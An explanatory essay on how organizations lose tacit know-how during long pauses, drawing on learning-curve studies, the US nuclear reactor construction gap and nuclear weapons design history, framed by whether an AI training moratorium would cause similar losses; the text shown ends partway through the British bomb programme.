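# How expertise was lost in nuclear construction and weapons design, and whether a long AI moratorium would do the same

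## What is lost when skilled work stops

Organizations that stop a difficult kind of work for years often struggle when they resume it. Economists call this loss of accumulated experience when output slows or stops "organizational forgetting", and they measure it as a rise in cost, time or errors. The United States has two long cases, both nuclear. Its utilities almost stopped building reactors for about three decades, and its government has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992. Two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia ran years late and billions of dollars over budget, and many observers partly blamed lost skill. Weapons scientists have worried about a similar loss among bomb designers.

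Some people propose an AI moratorium, an enforced halt to frontier training runs (the training of models at or near the largest scale and highest capability of their time). This raises the question of whether a technology that has halted for years can resume where it stopped. If developers lost some of their skill at training such models during the halt, it would keep slowing them after it ended. If they kept the skill, they could carry on at once, or even jump ahead by using chips and ideas that had accumulated in the meantime.

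### Tacit and explicit knowledge

Explicit knowledge is stored in documents, drawings, data or code, which other people can copy without the author's help. Tacit knowledge is skill and judgment that people hold and that nobody has fully written down, perhaps because nobody could. The chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea in mid-twentieth-century Britain. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis, 2013) quotes his summary that "we can know more than we can tell." Writers on the bomb generally use a definition from the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who argued that long disuse could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) quotes their definition, which says that tacit knowledge cannot "effectively be stored or transferred by entirely impersonal means". People have to learn it through contact with someone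 who has it, or work it out again.

The classic evidence comes from the TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric") laser, a small device in which short electrical pulses cross carbon dioxide at ordinary air pressure, each ending before an arc can form. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it in early 1970. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed scientists in depth at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and later conducted interviews at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had spread. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

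Yet nobody Collins spoke to had got a TEA laser working from written sources alone, although several had tried and much had already been published. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that had a working laser, often repeatedly, and in four of the twelve transfers Collins mapped, someone had moved between laboratories for a longer stay. Intermediaries who had not built a laser themselves were no help. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never made the laser work, and both failed.

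The details missing from the articles could be very ordinary. In the Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins described builders who worked from a circuit diagram and naturally put the big, heavy capacitor on the bench. This made the lead to the top electrode too long, so its inductance (its opposition to rapid changes in current) was too high and the laser did not lase. A visitor to a working laboratory would have seen the metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode and copied it without needing to know why.

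The experts did not always know which details mattered either. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A laboratory that tried to follow the equations found the job impossible. Meanwhile, another British group filed the shapes roughly from templates and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both methods worked. Experts who are wrong about which details matter will write down the wrong things, even if they are conscientious.

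The study does not prove that the knowledge could not be written down, though. Secrecy was part of the problem. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article contains "always enough to show that you've done it" and never enough to let anyone else do it. The field was also only a few years old, and Collins thought it unusually well suited to making the point. A later article did give scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. The American laboratory that set out to follow it began by telephoning its authors to check the tolerances, and Collins published before the result was known. Reinvention was also possible, since a British defence laboratory and a French one were at most six months behind the Canadians with the more advanced version of the laser.

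Tacit knowledge can also be built into equipment. Dennis gives the example of PCR, the reaction biologists use to copy DNA. In its early days, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work. Manufacturers have since put that skill into a machine, and users only need to learn to run it.

The time it takes to recover missing know-how varies enormously. Iranian engineers had the materials and plenty of information for building uranium centrifuges, but a significant number of the machines became unbalanced and disintegrated. Carrigan recounts that this happened because technicians were assembling the parts with bare hands and leaving traces of sweat and skin on them. The engineers worked this out themselves, after losing some centrifuges and probably some weeks. Recovery took far longer when Russian physicists measured the quality factor of sapphire, which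 is roughly how long a crystal keeps ringing after it is struck. Western laboratories did not manage to repeat the measurements until about twenty years later, in 1999. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, attributes at least some of that delay to tacit knowledge that had not reached them. Dennis's judgment on weapons programmes seems about right for all these cases. A lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop a programme, but it makes early failures more common and the whole effort slower and more expensive.

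All of these laboratories, however, could in principle call an expert. After a long hiatus, the experts may have died and the laboratory may have closed, so a builder who gets stuck can no longer visit a working example.

### Five different losses

People who speak of "lost expertise" usually run together several things that happen at different speeds and call for different repairs.

People forget skills they stop using. *Forgetting and the Learning Curve* reports a laboratory experiment in which 35 paid subjects, 31 of whom produced usable data, spent four to eight hours learning to take apart and reassemble a mechanical apparatus, then returned up to 114 days later. Forgetting was considerable for procedural tasks, which require remembering a sequence of steps, and perhaps negligible for tasks of continuous control, such as riding a bicycle. How much people forgot depended on how much they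 had learned and how long they had been away. Forgetting is probably the least serious of the five losses, because the person is still there and can practise.

When skilled work stops, experienced people leave without having trained successors. The Berkeley group that invented the cyclotron, an early atom-smasher, had published many papers on it, but when the physicist Merle Tuve wanted one at the Carnegie Institution in Washington, he brought in a graduate of the group. This works only while people with that training are still alive. An organization with no work has little reason to hire apprentices, so its experienced staff age together during a hiatus. An engineer who is 35 when work stops is 45 after ten years and can still teach, but is 65 after thirty.

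A team can dissolve even though all its members are still working elsewhere. Levitt and March (1988) describe an organization's routines as recorded in a collective memory that "often endures but is sometimes lost". Much of this memory is about other people, such as who has to check a drawing, whose worries deserve attention, and what people on site do when a part arrives out of tolerance. Rehiring the same people one at a time, under new managers, does not bring it back.

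When skilled work stops, suppliers and facilities close. This is mostly a loss of capacity, and a factory can be rebuilt with money. But the factory's workers also had tacit knowledge that the customer never had and may not have known about. The customer may discover this loss only when a new supplier's parts fail inspection.

Explicit knowledge lasts longer than memory, but the records that hold it become unusable unless someone maintains them. Some files are in formats that no current machine opens, and some drawings show the design as it was before the workshop changed it. Other records are legible but leave out what everyone in the building once knew. Electrode equations, for example, led one laser laboratory to pursue more precision than it needed.

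A cost overrun after a gap could come from any of these or from something else. Most attempts to measure forgetting do not distinguish between these causes.

### How fast organizations forget

On a learning curve, the cost of making one more unit falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative output doubles. The basic curve counts all past output equally as experience, but if organizations forget, recent output should predict today's costs better than old output does. Economists estimate the rate of forgetting by finding how much less weight they must give older output to fit the labour hours they observe.

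Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, measured how quickly shipyards lost experience. They used monthly production records from the American yards that built Liberty ships, the standardized cargo ships of the Second World War. These yards suited the study because many built nearly the same ship, and their output rose and fell at different times. César Hidalgo, who studies how knowledge accumulates in economies, puts the loss rate at 15% to 25% a month in a passage quoted in kingcnut's *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*. At 25% a month, a yard that stopped work would have about 3% of its experience left after a year.

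That is hard to believe of a workforce that had riveted and welded for years, and the estimate did not hold up well. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) used primary sources from the National Archives to build a richer data set and control for changes in the mix of ships. Without that control, a yard that switches to an unfamiliar vessel can appear to have forgotten how to build the old one. Thompson's rates were much smaller than the earlier ones and "may well be zero". Hidalgo summarizes the same work as a loss of 3% to 6% a month and concludes that an idle yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year. That holds at 6%, but at 3% it would take nearly two years. The two careful analyses of the same shipyards differ several-fold, mainly because one had better records.

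Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, studied the labour hours that went into successive Lockheed L-1011 airliners. Lockheed built about 250 of them between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s. Orders collapsed mid-run and then partly recovered, and hours per aircraft rose, although a simple learning curve predicted that they would keep falling. Benkard attributed the rise to forgetting, and estimated that Lockheed lost about 4% of its experience a month, or 39% a year. But Lockheed also introduced a new variant during the run, and it is hard to separate forgetting from everything else that goes wrong when a production line slows down and speeds up using data from one firm and one product.

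Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012) raised this objection in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting*. Two of the three had worked on the costs of the MD-80 airliner at McDonnell Douglas in the 1980s. Clement (2011) describes their argument in *Is forgetting a problem?*. They added parts shortages, strikes and grounded aircraft to the model. Grounded aircraft matter because airlines may demand that the factory take replacement parts from unfinished planes. With these additions, the model closely matched the MD-80's actual costs, including a period when costs were high even as output rose, and forgetting explained little. For the L-1011, they lacked Lockheed's figures on parts shortages and had to use a proxy, but forgetting explained less there too.

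They also looked at strikes, which are close to a natural experiment. Line workers are away while supervisors and managers stay, so individuals can forget but the organization should keep most of its knowledge. Costs at both companies rose slightly around a strike and soon returned to normal. This is good evidence that a short interruption does little harm if the core of the team stays together, but it doesn't show what happens when an interruption disbands the team.

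The effect looks real and moderate outside heavy manufacturing. In *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?*, Agrawal and Muthulingam (2015) examined 2,732 quality improvements at 295 suppliers to a car maker and found that some of the gains wore off. Forgetting affected 16% of the gains from learning by doing, according to the Illinois News Bureau.

Estimates of how much experience is lost each month range from none to a quarter, and the high ones have tended to shrink as the data improved. Benkard's 4% is a defensible middle figure. None of these studies observed a long stop. The Liberty programme was over in about four years, the L-1011 line slowed without closing, and the strikes ended. Nearly all the measurements cover periods when the experienced people were still of working age and the suppliers were still in business.

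### The forgetting model and where it breaks

The standard model keeps a running stock of experience, K. Each month the organization retains a share λ of the stock and adds that month's output, q:

K(t+1) = λK(t) + q(t)

Unit cost is proportional to K to the power −b, where b sets how steeply cost falls as experience grows. If cost falls 20% with each doubling of K, then 2 to the power −b equals 0.8, and b is about 0.32.

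When λ is 1, the organization forgets nothing, and its experience, K, equals the number of units it has ever built. When λ is 0.96, it loses 4% of K each month, so K eventually levels off at any steady rate of production, however high. A company that makes four units a month levels off at a K of 100, where each month's output replaces that month's loss.

If that company stops production, a fraction λⁿ of its experience K remains after n months. After a year, 61% is left, and the next unit would cost 17% more than the last one did. After ten years, less than 1% is left, and the next unit would cost nearly five times as much as the last one did. The table extends the calculation to thirty years and adds two corrections.

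| Length of gap | Experience left | Unit cost, plain formula | Unit cost, capped at that of the first unit | Unit cost if a tenth of experience never decays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 61% | 1.17 times | 1.17 times | 1.15 times |
| 5 years | 9% | 2.2 times | 2.2 times | 1.7 times |
| 10 years | 0.7% | 4.8 times | 4.4 times | 2.1 times |
| 30 years | under a millionth | 113 times | 4.4 times | 2.1 times |

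The estimate for a one-year gap depends heavily on the loss rate. Hidalgo reads Thompson as finding a loss of 3% to 6% a month, which would raise unit cost by 12% to 27% after a year. At the 25% a month once estimated for the Liberty shipyards, unit cost would triple. If Thompson's lower estimate is right, the gap would not raise unit cost.

The thirty-year figure is absurd at any of the positive rates. By the same learning curve, a company with a K of 100 paid about 4.4 times its present unit cost for its first unit, when it had no experience of the product. A company that restarts after thirty years cannot know less than it did then. Yet the plain formula passes 4.4 times the present cost after a little over nine years and keeps climbing, because K falls below one unit towards zero, and a negative power of a number close to zero is enormous. Economists fitted the curve to producers with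 plenty of experience, and it has no sensible meaning when K is a ten-thousandth of an aircraft.

Forgetting can therefore raise costs only to about the level of the first unit. This limit is approximate because conditions have changed since then. The returning builder knows that the technology can work, which the pioneers did not, and probably has better computers and tools. But regulations may be stricter and the surrounding industry smaller, which can push the cost well above that of the first unit. If a restarted programme costs far more than the original first unit did, after inflation, lost skill in the builder's own organization cannot be the whole explanation.

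Written knowledge changes the curve more than any plausible adjustment to the loss rate. Suppose a tenth of the company's experience is explicit, or built into equipment that survives, and does not decay. Then K never falls below a tenth of its old level, and unit cost never rises above 2.1 times what it was, however long the gap. If a quarter survives, the ceiling is about 1.6 times, and if half survives, it is 1.25 times. Over thirty years the loss rate hardly matters, because the remaining, tacit part disappears whether it fades at 2% a month or 8%.

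In the model, that surviving share is fixed, but the laser study gives a reason to doubt this. Records are more useful to people who have done the work, so their value falls as the last practitioners retire, even if every page is intact. If the tenth that survives on paper becomes only as useful as a twentieth, the ceiling rises from 2.1 times to 2.6. The smooth exponential is also doubtful over long periods. Retirements bunch together and a factory closes on a particular day, so losses probably come in steps, with little harm for some years and then a lot at once.

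Relearning, the recovery of lost skill by doing the work again, is usually faster than learning was the first time. The formula leaves this out, since it makes no distinction between a company whose K has fallen to ten and one whose K has just risen to ten. It does show how much recovery depends on volume. If the company in the example went back to four units a month, it would regain half the experience it had lost in about seventeen months. A company that built one unit a year, and forgot at the same 4% a month, would never hold more than about two units' worth of experience. Reactor builders also build only one or two units at a time, though nobody has shown that they forget at the rate of an aircraft factory.

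## US reactor building before and during the gap, 1960s to 2005

### Boom and collapse

American utilities ordered 7 reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 29 in 1967. After a lull, they ordered 108 between 1972 and 1974, with a peak of 42 in 1973. They ordered only 13 over the next four years, the last two in 1978, and none for the rest of the century. They had ordered 259 reactors since 1953 and cancelled 124, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*.

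Utilities had largely stopped ordering reactors four years before the accident often blamed for the decline, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. They had already cancelled 53 reactors by the end of 1978. Congress's research office, the Office of Technology Assessment (1984), pointed to slow growth in electricity demand, high interest rates and public opposition in *Survival of the Nuclear Industry in the United States and Abroad*. The accident brought new safety requirements for plants still under construction, and utilities cancelled another 71 reactors between 1979 and 1995.

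Reactor building continued after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Of the 132 reactors that had received full-power licences by 2003, 51 received them after the accident, nearly all by 1990. For most of the 1980s, the US nuclear industry started few new projects but was still completing many earlier ones.

### How long the gap was

The phrase "thirty years without building" fits some stages of the work better than others. Regulators issued their last two old-style construction permits in 1979 and approved no more reactors until 2012, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Commercial Nuclear Power Plant Licensing History 1955–2024*. The World Nuclear Association, in *Nuclear Power in the USA*, dates the last construction start to 1977 and the next to 2013. Orders have two possible end dates, because utilities kept ordering reactors that they never finished. The last order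 that a utility did not later cancel was in 1973, according to the Electricity Forum, in *Seven companies might announce new U.S. nuclear plant*. The table dates the return of orders to March 2008, when Southern Company applied for a licence for the Vogtle project.

| Stage of the work | Last before the gap | First after it | Length of gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any order | 1978 | about 2008 | about 30 years |
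| Order that led to a finished reactor | 1973 | about 2008 | about 35 years |
| Construction approval | 1979 | 2012 | 33 years |
| Construction start | 1977 | 2013 | 36 years |
| Completion, counting Watts Bar 2 | 1996 | 2016 | 20 years |
| Completion, leaving out Watts Bar 2 | 1996 | 2023 | 27 years |

Watts Bar 2, in Tennessee, is a partial exception to the gap. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, received a construction permit for it in 1973 and later stopped work with the reactor unfinished. Its twin, Watts Bar 1, started up in 1996. Work on the second unit had resumed by 2010, when the Energy Information Administration, in *Nuclear Energy*, expected it to be running in 2013. It entered service in 2016. The project gave some people practice in completing and testing a reactor, but because they were finishing a 1970s design in existing buildings, nobody there had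 to turn a new design into construction drawings or organize a site from bare ground.

Different skills therefore went unused for different lengths of time. Electricians who were young during the last rush of completions could still have been working when construction of a new reactor began in 2013, but most managers who had set up a site in 1977 would have retired by then.

### Costs rose while the industry was still building

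US reactor costs soared through the 1970s and 1980s, even though utilities were finishing several reactors a year and gaining experience. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) drew on five decades of US data, including the overnight costs of 107 plants. (Overnight cost is what a plant would cost if it were built instantly, with no interest during construction.) The paper found that costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Applied to these figures, the forgetting model would imply that the industry could save money by forgetting, which is absurd, so something other than skill was driving costs up.

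An industry average can mislead because utilities were also moving to new designs, so Eash-Gates and colleagues looked separately at the four standard reactor designs that had passed eight gigawatts of installed capacity in the United States. Costs rose for all four, although one set of industry guidelines predicts that beyond eight gigawatts they will fall 6% with each further doubling of capacity. The first plant of each design was the cheapest in three of the four cases and among the cheapest in the fourth, even though first-of-a-kind plants are expected to cost more because they carry one-time design, licensing and supplier costs.

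Builders may still have learned from experience. The later plants were built under stricter rules, and plants with the same reactor could differ considerably in everything around it. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) cites an older estimate that overnight cost fell 7% each time an architect-engineer, the firm that designs the plant around the reactor, doubled the number of plants it had built. Individual firms were probably improving, but more slowly than the job was getting harder.

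Eash-Gates and colleagues split the cost of a standard Westinghouse plant into 61 accounts and compared 1976 with 1987. The reactor design was the same in both years. Indirect costs caused 72% of the cost increase. These cover work that supports construction without becoming part of the plant, such as engineering, purchasing, scheduling, on-site supervision and temporary buildings. Most indirect costs are "soft" costs, meaning they are unrelated to hardware, and soft costs made up more than half of the total increase.

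Productivity in nuclear construction fell five to six times as fast as in the construction industry as a whole, with the steepest drop just after Three Mile Island. Between 1976 and 1987, output per hour on the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete structure around the reactor, fell by 40% for steel and by half for concrete. The engineers who compiled the underlying data blamed many causes, including additional safety rules, design changes during construction, rework and falling morale. According to interviews from the period, craft workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, largely because they lacked materials or tools, or because crews from different trades were in each other's way.

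Some American builders did much better than others. Forsyth and colleagues use two cost models for reactors of the same size and type entering service in 1987. The plant with median experience cost $2.53 billion before interest and took 98 months to build, while the plant representing better projects cost $1.46 billion and took 72 months. The typical project cost 74% more than the better one, even though the industry had more recent practice then than it has had since. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that American plants cost about 80% more than French ones and took roughly twice as many working hours per kilowatt.

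American projects were already running far over budget before the gap, which weakens the claim that the gap caused the later overruns. Plants begun after 1970 had exceeded their estimated overnight cost by an average of 241%. Blaming the gap requires evidence that later projects did worse than the same industry would have done without it. Going by the 7% estimate, an architect-engineer that had built sixteen plants would have costs roughly 25% lower than on its first, so forgetting everything would raise its costs by about a third. That would be a serious loss, but it is less than half the cost difference between a typical project and a good one in 1987.

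Building continuously may still have helped more than this suggests. Japan kept building, and Eash-Gates and colleagues cite research that found costs there were stable between 1980 and 2011, partly because of supportive national policy. American builders might also have brought their costs under control in the 1990s if they had had reactors to build, but we can't tell from the US record.

### What the productivity figures show about the gap

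Two further results from Eash-Gates and colleagues span the gap, but neither is a measure of lost skill. The first is that the direct cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, with about 80% of the rise coming after 1987. The largest single cause of the later increase was the thicker steel shell of the AP1000, the Westinghouse design chosen for Vogtle. The AP1000 cools itself in an emergency partly by letting air flow between the steel shell and the concrete around it, so the two layers have to stand separately, and the steel is five times as thick as before. Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute about a third of the whole rise since 1976 to prescriptive safety requirements. The containment was only 3% to 4% of total plant cost in 1976 and 1987, so the analysis is more useful for showing how costs rise than for explaining the cost of a whole plant.

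The second result is that labour productivity at recent plants was far lower than the industry expected. At Vogtle and at V.C. Summer, a similar project in South Carolina, workers installed steel three to four times more slowly than cost-estimating guidelines assumed, and concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly. But before the gap, in the years after Three Mile Island, average rates for both materials were already two to three times slower than the guidelines. Compared with the rates crews achieved in the 1980s, steel work at the two recent plants was only a little slower, while concrete work was roughly three to six times slower.

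Lost skill could explain much of the concrete figure. Eash-Gates and colleagues list gaps in skills and training among the possible causes of low productivity, along with the extra inspection that the AP1000's prefabricated modules required. But both sites were building the same new design, so they don't show how much of the problem came from inexperienced crews and how much from an unfamiliar plant.

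### What disappeared

In the early 1980s, about 90,000 people worked in the American nuclear industry, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. Half ran and maintained reactors. The other half designed plants or made reactors and components, and their jobs depended far more on new orders.

Component suppliers felt the collapse first. A company that makes safety-related parts usually needs an "N-stamp", a certificate from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers showing that it meets nuclear quality rules. At the end of 1982, about 400 companies in the United States and Canada held some 900 stamps, but the number of American holders had dropped by 15% to 20% since 1979. Keeping a stamp cost between $25,000 and $150,000 a year, mostly for staff and paperwork. One supplier sold a valve for about $300, or $4,000 with the stamp. Without new plants to supply, many small firms could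 not justify the expense, and reactor manufacturers expected to lose two-thirds of their suppliers within three to five years. Announced factory closures had already cut the country's capacity to supply nuclear plants by about two-thirds. In 1983 the Tennessee Valley Authority auctioned off the contents of its abandoned Phipps Bend site, including 562 valves, 128 pumps and 239 welding machines.

The Office of Technology Assessment also predicted that the industry could survive three to five years without orders, though the next project would be delayed by about a year, or less if utilities bought parts abroad. It expected a gap of ten years or more to be much worse. Utilities would then depend on foreign suppliers and perhaps foreign designs, and would struggle to find welders with nuclear certification. One engineering executive expected the worst difficulty to be "administrative", meaning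 that managers would have to relearn how to control thousands of connected decisions. A supplier said his staff knew whom to call about a regulation and which laboratories were best at earthquake testing. If they had to start over years later, he said, a question that took them an afternoon would take three to four months.

Twenty-one years later, the Energy Department commissioned an inventory of the country's remaining capacity to build reactors. D'Olier (2005), in *DOE NP2010 Nuclear Power Plant Construction Infrastructure Assessment*, found that no American company was making reactor pressure vessels, the thick steel vessels that hold the fuel. Steam generators would also have to be imported. Pressure vessels need forged steel rings up to 24 feet across and 127 tons, which only Japan Steel Works could make to nuclear standards. Smith-Kevern (2010), in *Nuclear Infrastructure Support*,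 told an industry audience that the department was still studying whether a domestic source was viable.

Skilled labour was scarce but still available. D'Olier estimated that building one reactor would need about 1,600 craft workers at the peak of construction, along with 40 quality-control inspectors, and expected shortages of boilermakers, pipefitters, electricians and ironworkers. Only some of the people who built coal and gas plants had the skills for nuclear work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission would need several hundred more staff for licensing and inspection. The supply of welders was less of a problem than the Office of Technology Assessment had feared, because unions and colleges were running or preparing training programmes.

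D'Olier was optimistic overall, concluding that American and foreign firms together could support eight new reactors between 2010 and 2017. That was a reasonable assessment of capacity, which an inventory can measure. Teams that know how to run a nuclear project are much harder to count, and D'Olier warned that having the right people mattered more than having enough of them.

### Why running reactors did not preserve the skill of building them

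Over the same years, American utilities became much better at operating reactors. In 1980 the country's plants produced 56% of the electricity they could have generated at full power all year. This rose to 66% by 1990 and 88% by 2003. The 104 reactors of 2003 generated about a third more electricity than the 112 of 1990. Fuel manufacture continued because every plant needs refuelling about every eighteen months. Refuelling takes a sound knowledge of reactor physics.

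But refuelling crews practise a known procedure on a finished plant, whereas builders have to get thousands of people and parts to the right place in the right order, often while the drawings are still changing. Most of the construction money also goes on things that operators hardly touch. The National Academies' *Laying the Foundation for New and Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (2023) puts the reactor and the equipment around it at only 10% to 20% of overnight cost, and civil works (foundations and structures) at 40% to 50%.

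Work on existing plants kept some construction skills in use. Maintenance shutdowns employ pipefitters and boilermakers every spring and autumn, and engineers who modified old plants stayed familiar with nuclear rules. The largest loss was probably in management. A utility may need 150 to 200 technical and professional staff of its own to oversee a major project, and it has no reason to keep them through decades without one. The National Academies concluded that the typical American utility no longer had the people to plan and manage a reactor project, and linked severe overruns to that weakness.

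The Navy never stopped ordering reactors for its ships and submarines, which helped some manufacturers keep their technical staff. Its shipyards could also build modules for power plants, but D'Olier estimated that they would need a year or more to change their quality programmes and rearrange their workshops for civilian work.

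## Weapons design as an apprenticeship, 1945 to 1995

American weapons designers had no gap like the one in reactor building. Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory in New Mexico, produced the first atomic bombs in 1945, and a second laboratory opened at Livermore, California, in 1952. The two competed to design new warheads and, apart from one moratorium, tested them until 1992. Meanwhile, much of the underlying science became public, and most people who thought about disarmament assumed that nobody could uninvent the bomb. One group of American defence scholars compared the bomb's discovery to that of fire.

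*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that designers depend on tacit knowledge as well as on physics and documents, and that this knowledge might vanish if the design and production of nuclear weapons stopped for long enough ("say, two generations"). People could still make nuclear weapons afterwards, but they would in a sense have to reinvent them, because copying the remaining weapons, diagrams and instructions would not be enough. MacKenzie (1996) reprinted the article almost unchanged in *Knowing Machines*.

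This claim is more limited than the word "uninvention" suggests, because it is about how hard it would be to start again, not whether anyone could. "Two generations" seems to be a round figure for how long it would take for the last designers, and anyone they might have taught, to be gone. No country had ever stopped for that long, so the figure is not a measurement. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued indirectly, from the history of wartime Los Alamos, interviews with designers, and the experience of countries that built the bomb later.

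### Los Alamos was harder than the physicists expected

The idea of an atomic bomb was essentially complete by early 1943, when the physicist Robert Serber explained it to the first recruits at Los Alamos in five lectures. Some physicists thought little remained to be done. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory because he thought a bomb would be easy to put together once there was enough plutonium. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, had guessed in 1942 that three experienced people and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 43 people, including five secretaries, and Oppenheimer enlarged it only slightly.

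Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Part of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on the site, but MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute most of it to practical jobs that had looked simple at first. For example, the physicists had expected to buy one major component from the armed forces, but ended up doing most of its design and testing themselves. They hired an entomologist and other biologists who were good at handling tiny samples. The laboratory had been planned like a university physics department, but it became a large engineering organization in which most newcomers worked on one narrow task. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded in The Independent that technological skill had mattered as much as nuclear physics.

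Some of the knowledge the laboratory lacked was clearly tacit. Its theorists' work on one central problem was "too formal and mathematical" until Geoffrey Taylor, a British expert on the motion of fluids, joined them. Most of the simple, intuitive ideas that helped them understand the problem physically reportedly came from conversations with him.

The laboratory's worst crisis, however, came from a missing fact. In 1944 its scientists discovered that plutonium from reactors behaved differently from the tiny samples they had studied before. They had to abandon one of their planned weapons, and Oppenheimer's colleagues had to talk him out of resigning. Later teams could learn that fact by reading a sentence. The nuclear physics of 1943 was therefore not enough to build a bomb, but much of what was missing may have been explicit knowledge from metallurgy and engineering. MacKenzie and Spinardi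 admit this possibility. They tentatively think the record points the other way, but historians of the project had not been looking for tacit knowledge.

### What designers learned from their seniors

By the 1980s the laboratories had had forty years to document their work. Between 1989 and 1991 MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current or retired members of weapons laboratories, including designers and computing specialists. They discussed how people worked, but not how particular weapons worked, because the interviews were limited to unclassified matters. Some interviewees found the job so routine that they called it dull. Designers simulated explosions with computer programs, called "codes", that typically had between 100,000 and a million lines.

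Designers did not trust the codes to replace their own judgment, though if explicit knowledge could replace a designer in any field, it should have done so in this one. One designer said that the codes explained at most 95% of the physical phenomena, and sometimes only half. Designers adjusted each code to fit the results of nuclear tests, and would not use a new one until it reproduced the results of old tests. They thought a prediction was pretty good if the measured energy of the explosion came within 25% of it. Sometimes a code gave the right answer and nobody knew why, so nobody could be sure that it would be right about the next weapon.

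Designers filled these gaps with judgment. They had to know which parts of a code to trust, which approximations were safe, and whether a small change in a material or a manufacturing process mattered. One designer tried to put all this into a classified textbook but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic".

One interviewee said that a new designer who already knew the relevant physics needed five years to become useful, and another thought full training could take ten. By one count, the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of about eighty around 1976. Another interviewee counted about seventy, with forty at Livermore and thirty at Los Alamos. The counts probably differ because they reflect different ideas of who was good.

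Such a small group is easily lost if training stops. If fifty designers each work for thirty years after training, the laboratories need only one or two newly trained designers a year to replace those who retire. But if they train nobody for ten years, about a third of the group will retire without being replaced, and once training resumes, the first replacements will take another ten years to train.

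Designers also judged each other's work collectively. Younger designers took their simulations to seniors who had been through tests, and no design went into production without extensive review. A Livermore designer told the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson that perhaps one proposal in twenty reached the test schedule, and that he had seen men in tears at the reaction to their proposals. A test could then prove the seniors wrong. People seldom disputed that a weapon had failed, though they still argued about the cause.

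Manufacturing depended on the same people. In the late 1980s, Livermore's designers handled 150 to 200 requests a month for each weapon type from factories that wanted to know whether a nick or scratch on a part mattered. Livermore admitted in a 1987 report to Congress that the documentation had never been exact enough to ensure that a factory could reproduce a weapon. Plant workers learned to supply what it left out. The factories relied on knowing whom to call, as reactor suppliers did with regulations, but the entire country had only a few dozen people they could call.

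### Copying took longer than inventing

If documents were enough, a country with a good description of a working bomb should have been able to build one faster than the Americans did. The table uses MacKenzie and Spinardi's approximate dates for the first five nuclear powers.

| Country | Start of programme | First explosion | Years taken | Significant contact with an earlier design team | Began by copying |
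| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No known attempt |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | No | No known attempt |

The Soviet team worked from documents alone. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist who had gone to Los Alamos with the British mission, gave Soviet intelligence a rather detailed diagram and description of the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet bomb project, and a few trusted colleagues received the papers in the second half of 1945. They had already begun their own design but decided that copying the American one would be safer.

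The Soviet team still took four years, with Stalin's full backing. When Khariton listed 70 people he wanted for the new design centre, he was asked why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. He later recalled that the team had to repeat all the Americans' calculations and experiments. Some of this may have been caution, since they had good reason to check stolen papers. But the worst difficulties were in engineering, where the physicists had little experience. In 1948 General N. L. Dukhov, an experienced mechanical engineer, arrived as Khariton's deputy to take charge of that work. The finished weapon differed only slightly from the American one.

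Britain had people as well as information, since more than twenty members of its wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos, in many of the laboratory's divisions. They had to leave their written records behind when they went home, but some helped compile a working manual from memory. Fuchs, whose spying was still undiscovered, was especially helpful. The aim was to reproduce the American bomb without repeating "all the laborious Los Alamos work".

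They repeated much of it. The veterans could list the components and explain the principle, but often did not know how to make the parts. Twenty-odd people from a laboratory of 3,000 could bring home only a small part of what its staff knew. A 1944 plan had allowed fewer than 400 staff for all of Britain's atomic research, including reactors. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them on weapons. The team also changed the design in 1950, because of a safety worry about assembling the weapon in flight, and again in 1951, so Britain's bomb was not a copy. Lack of skill delayed the work, but so did having less money and the reluctance of other government bodies to release skilled staff.

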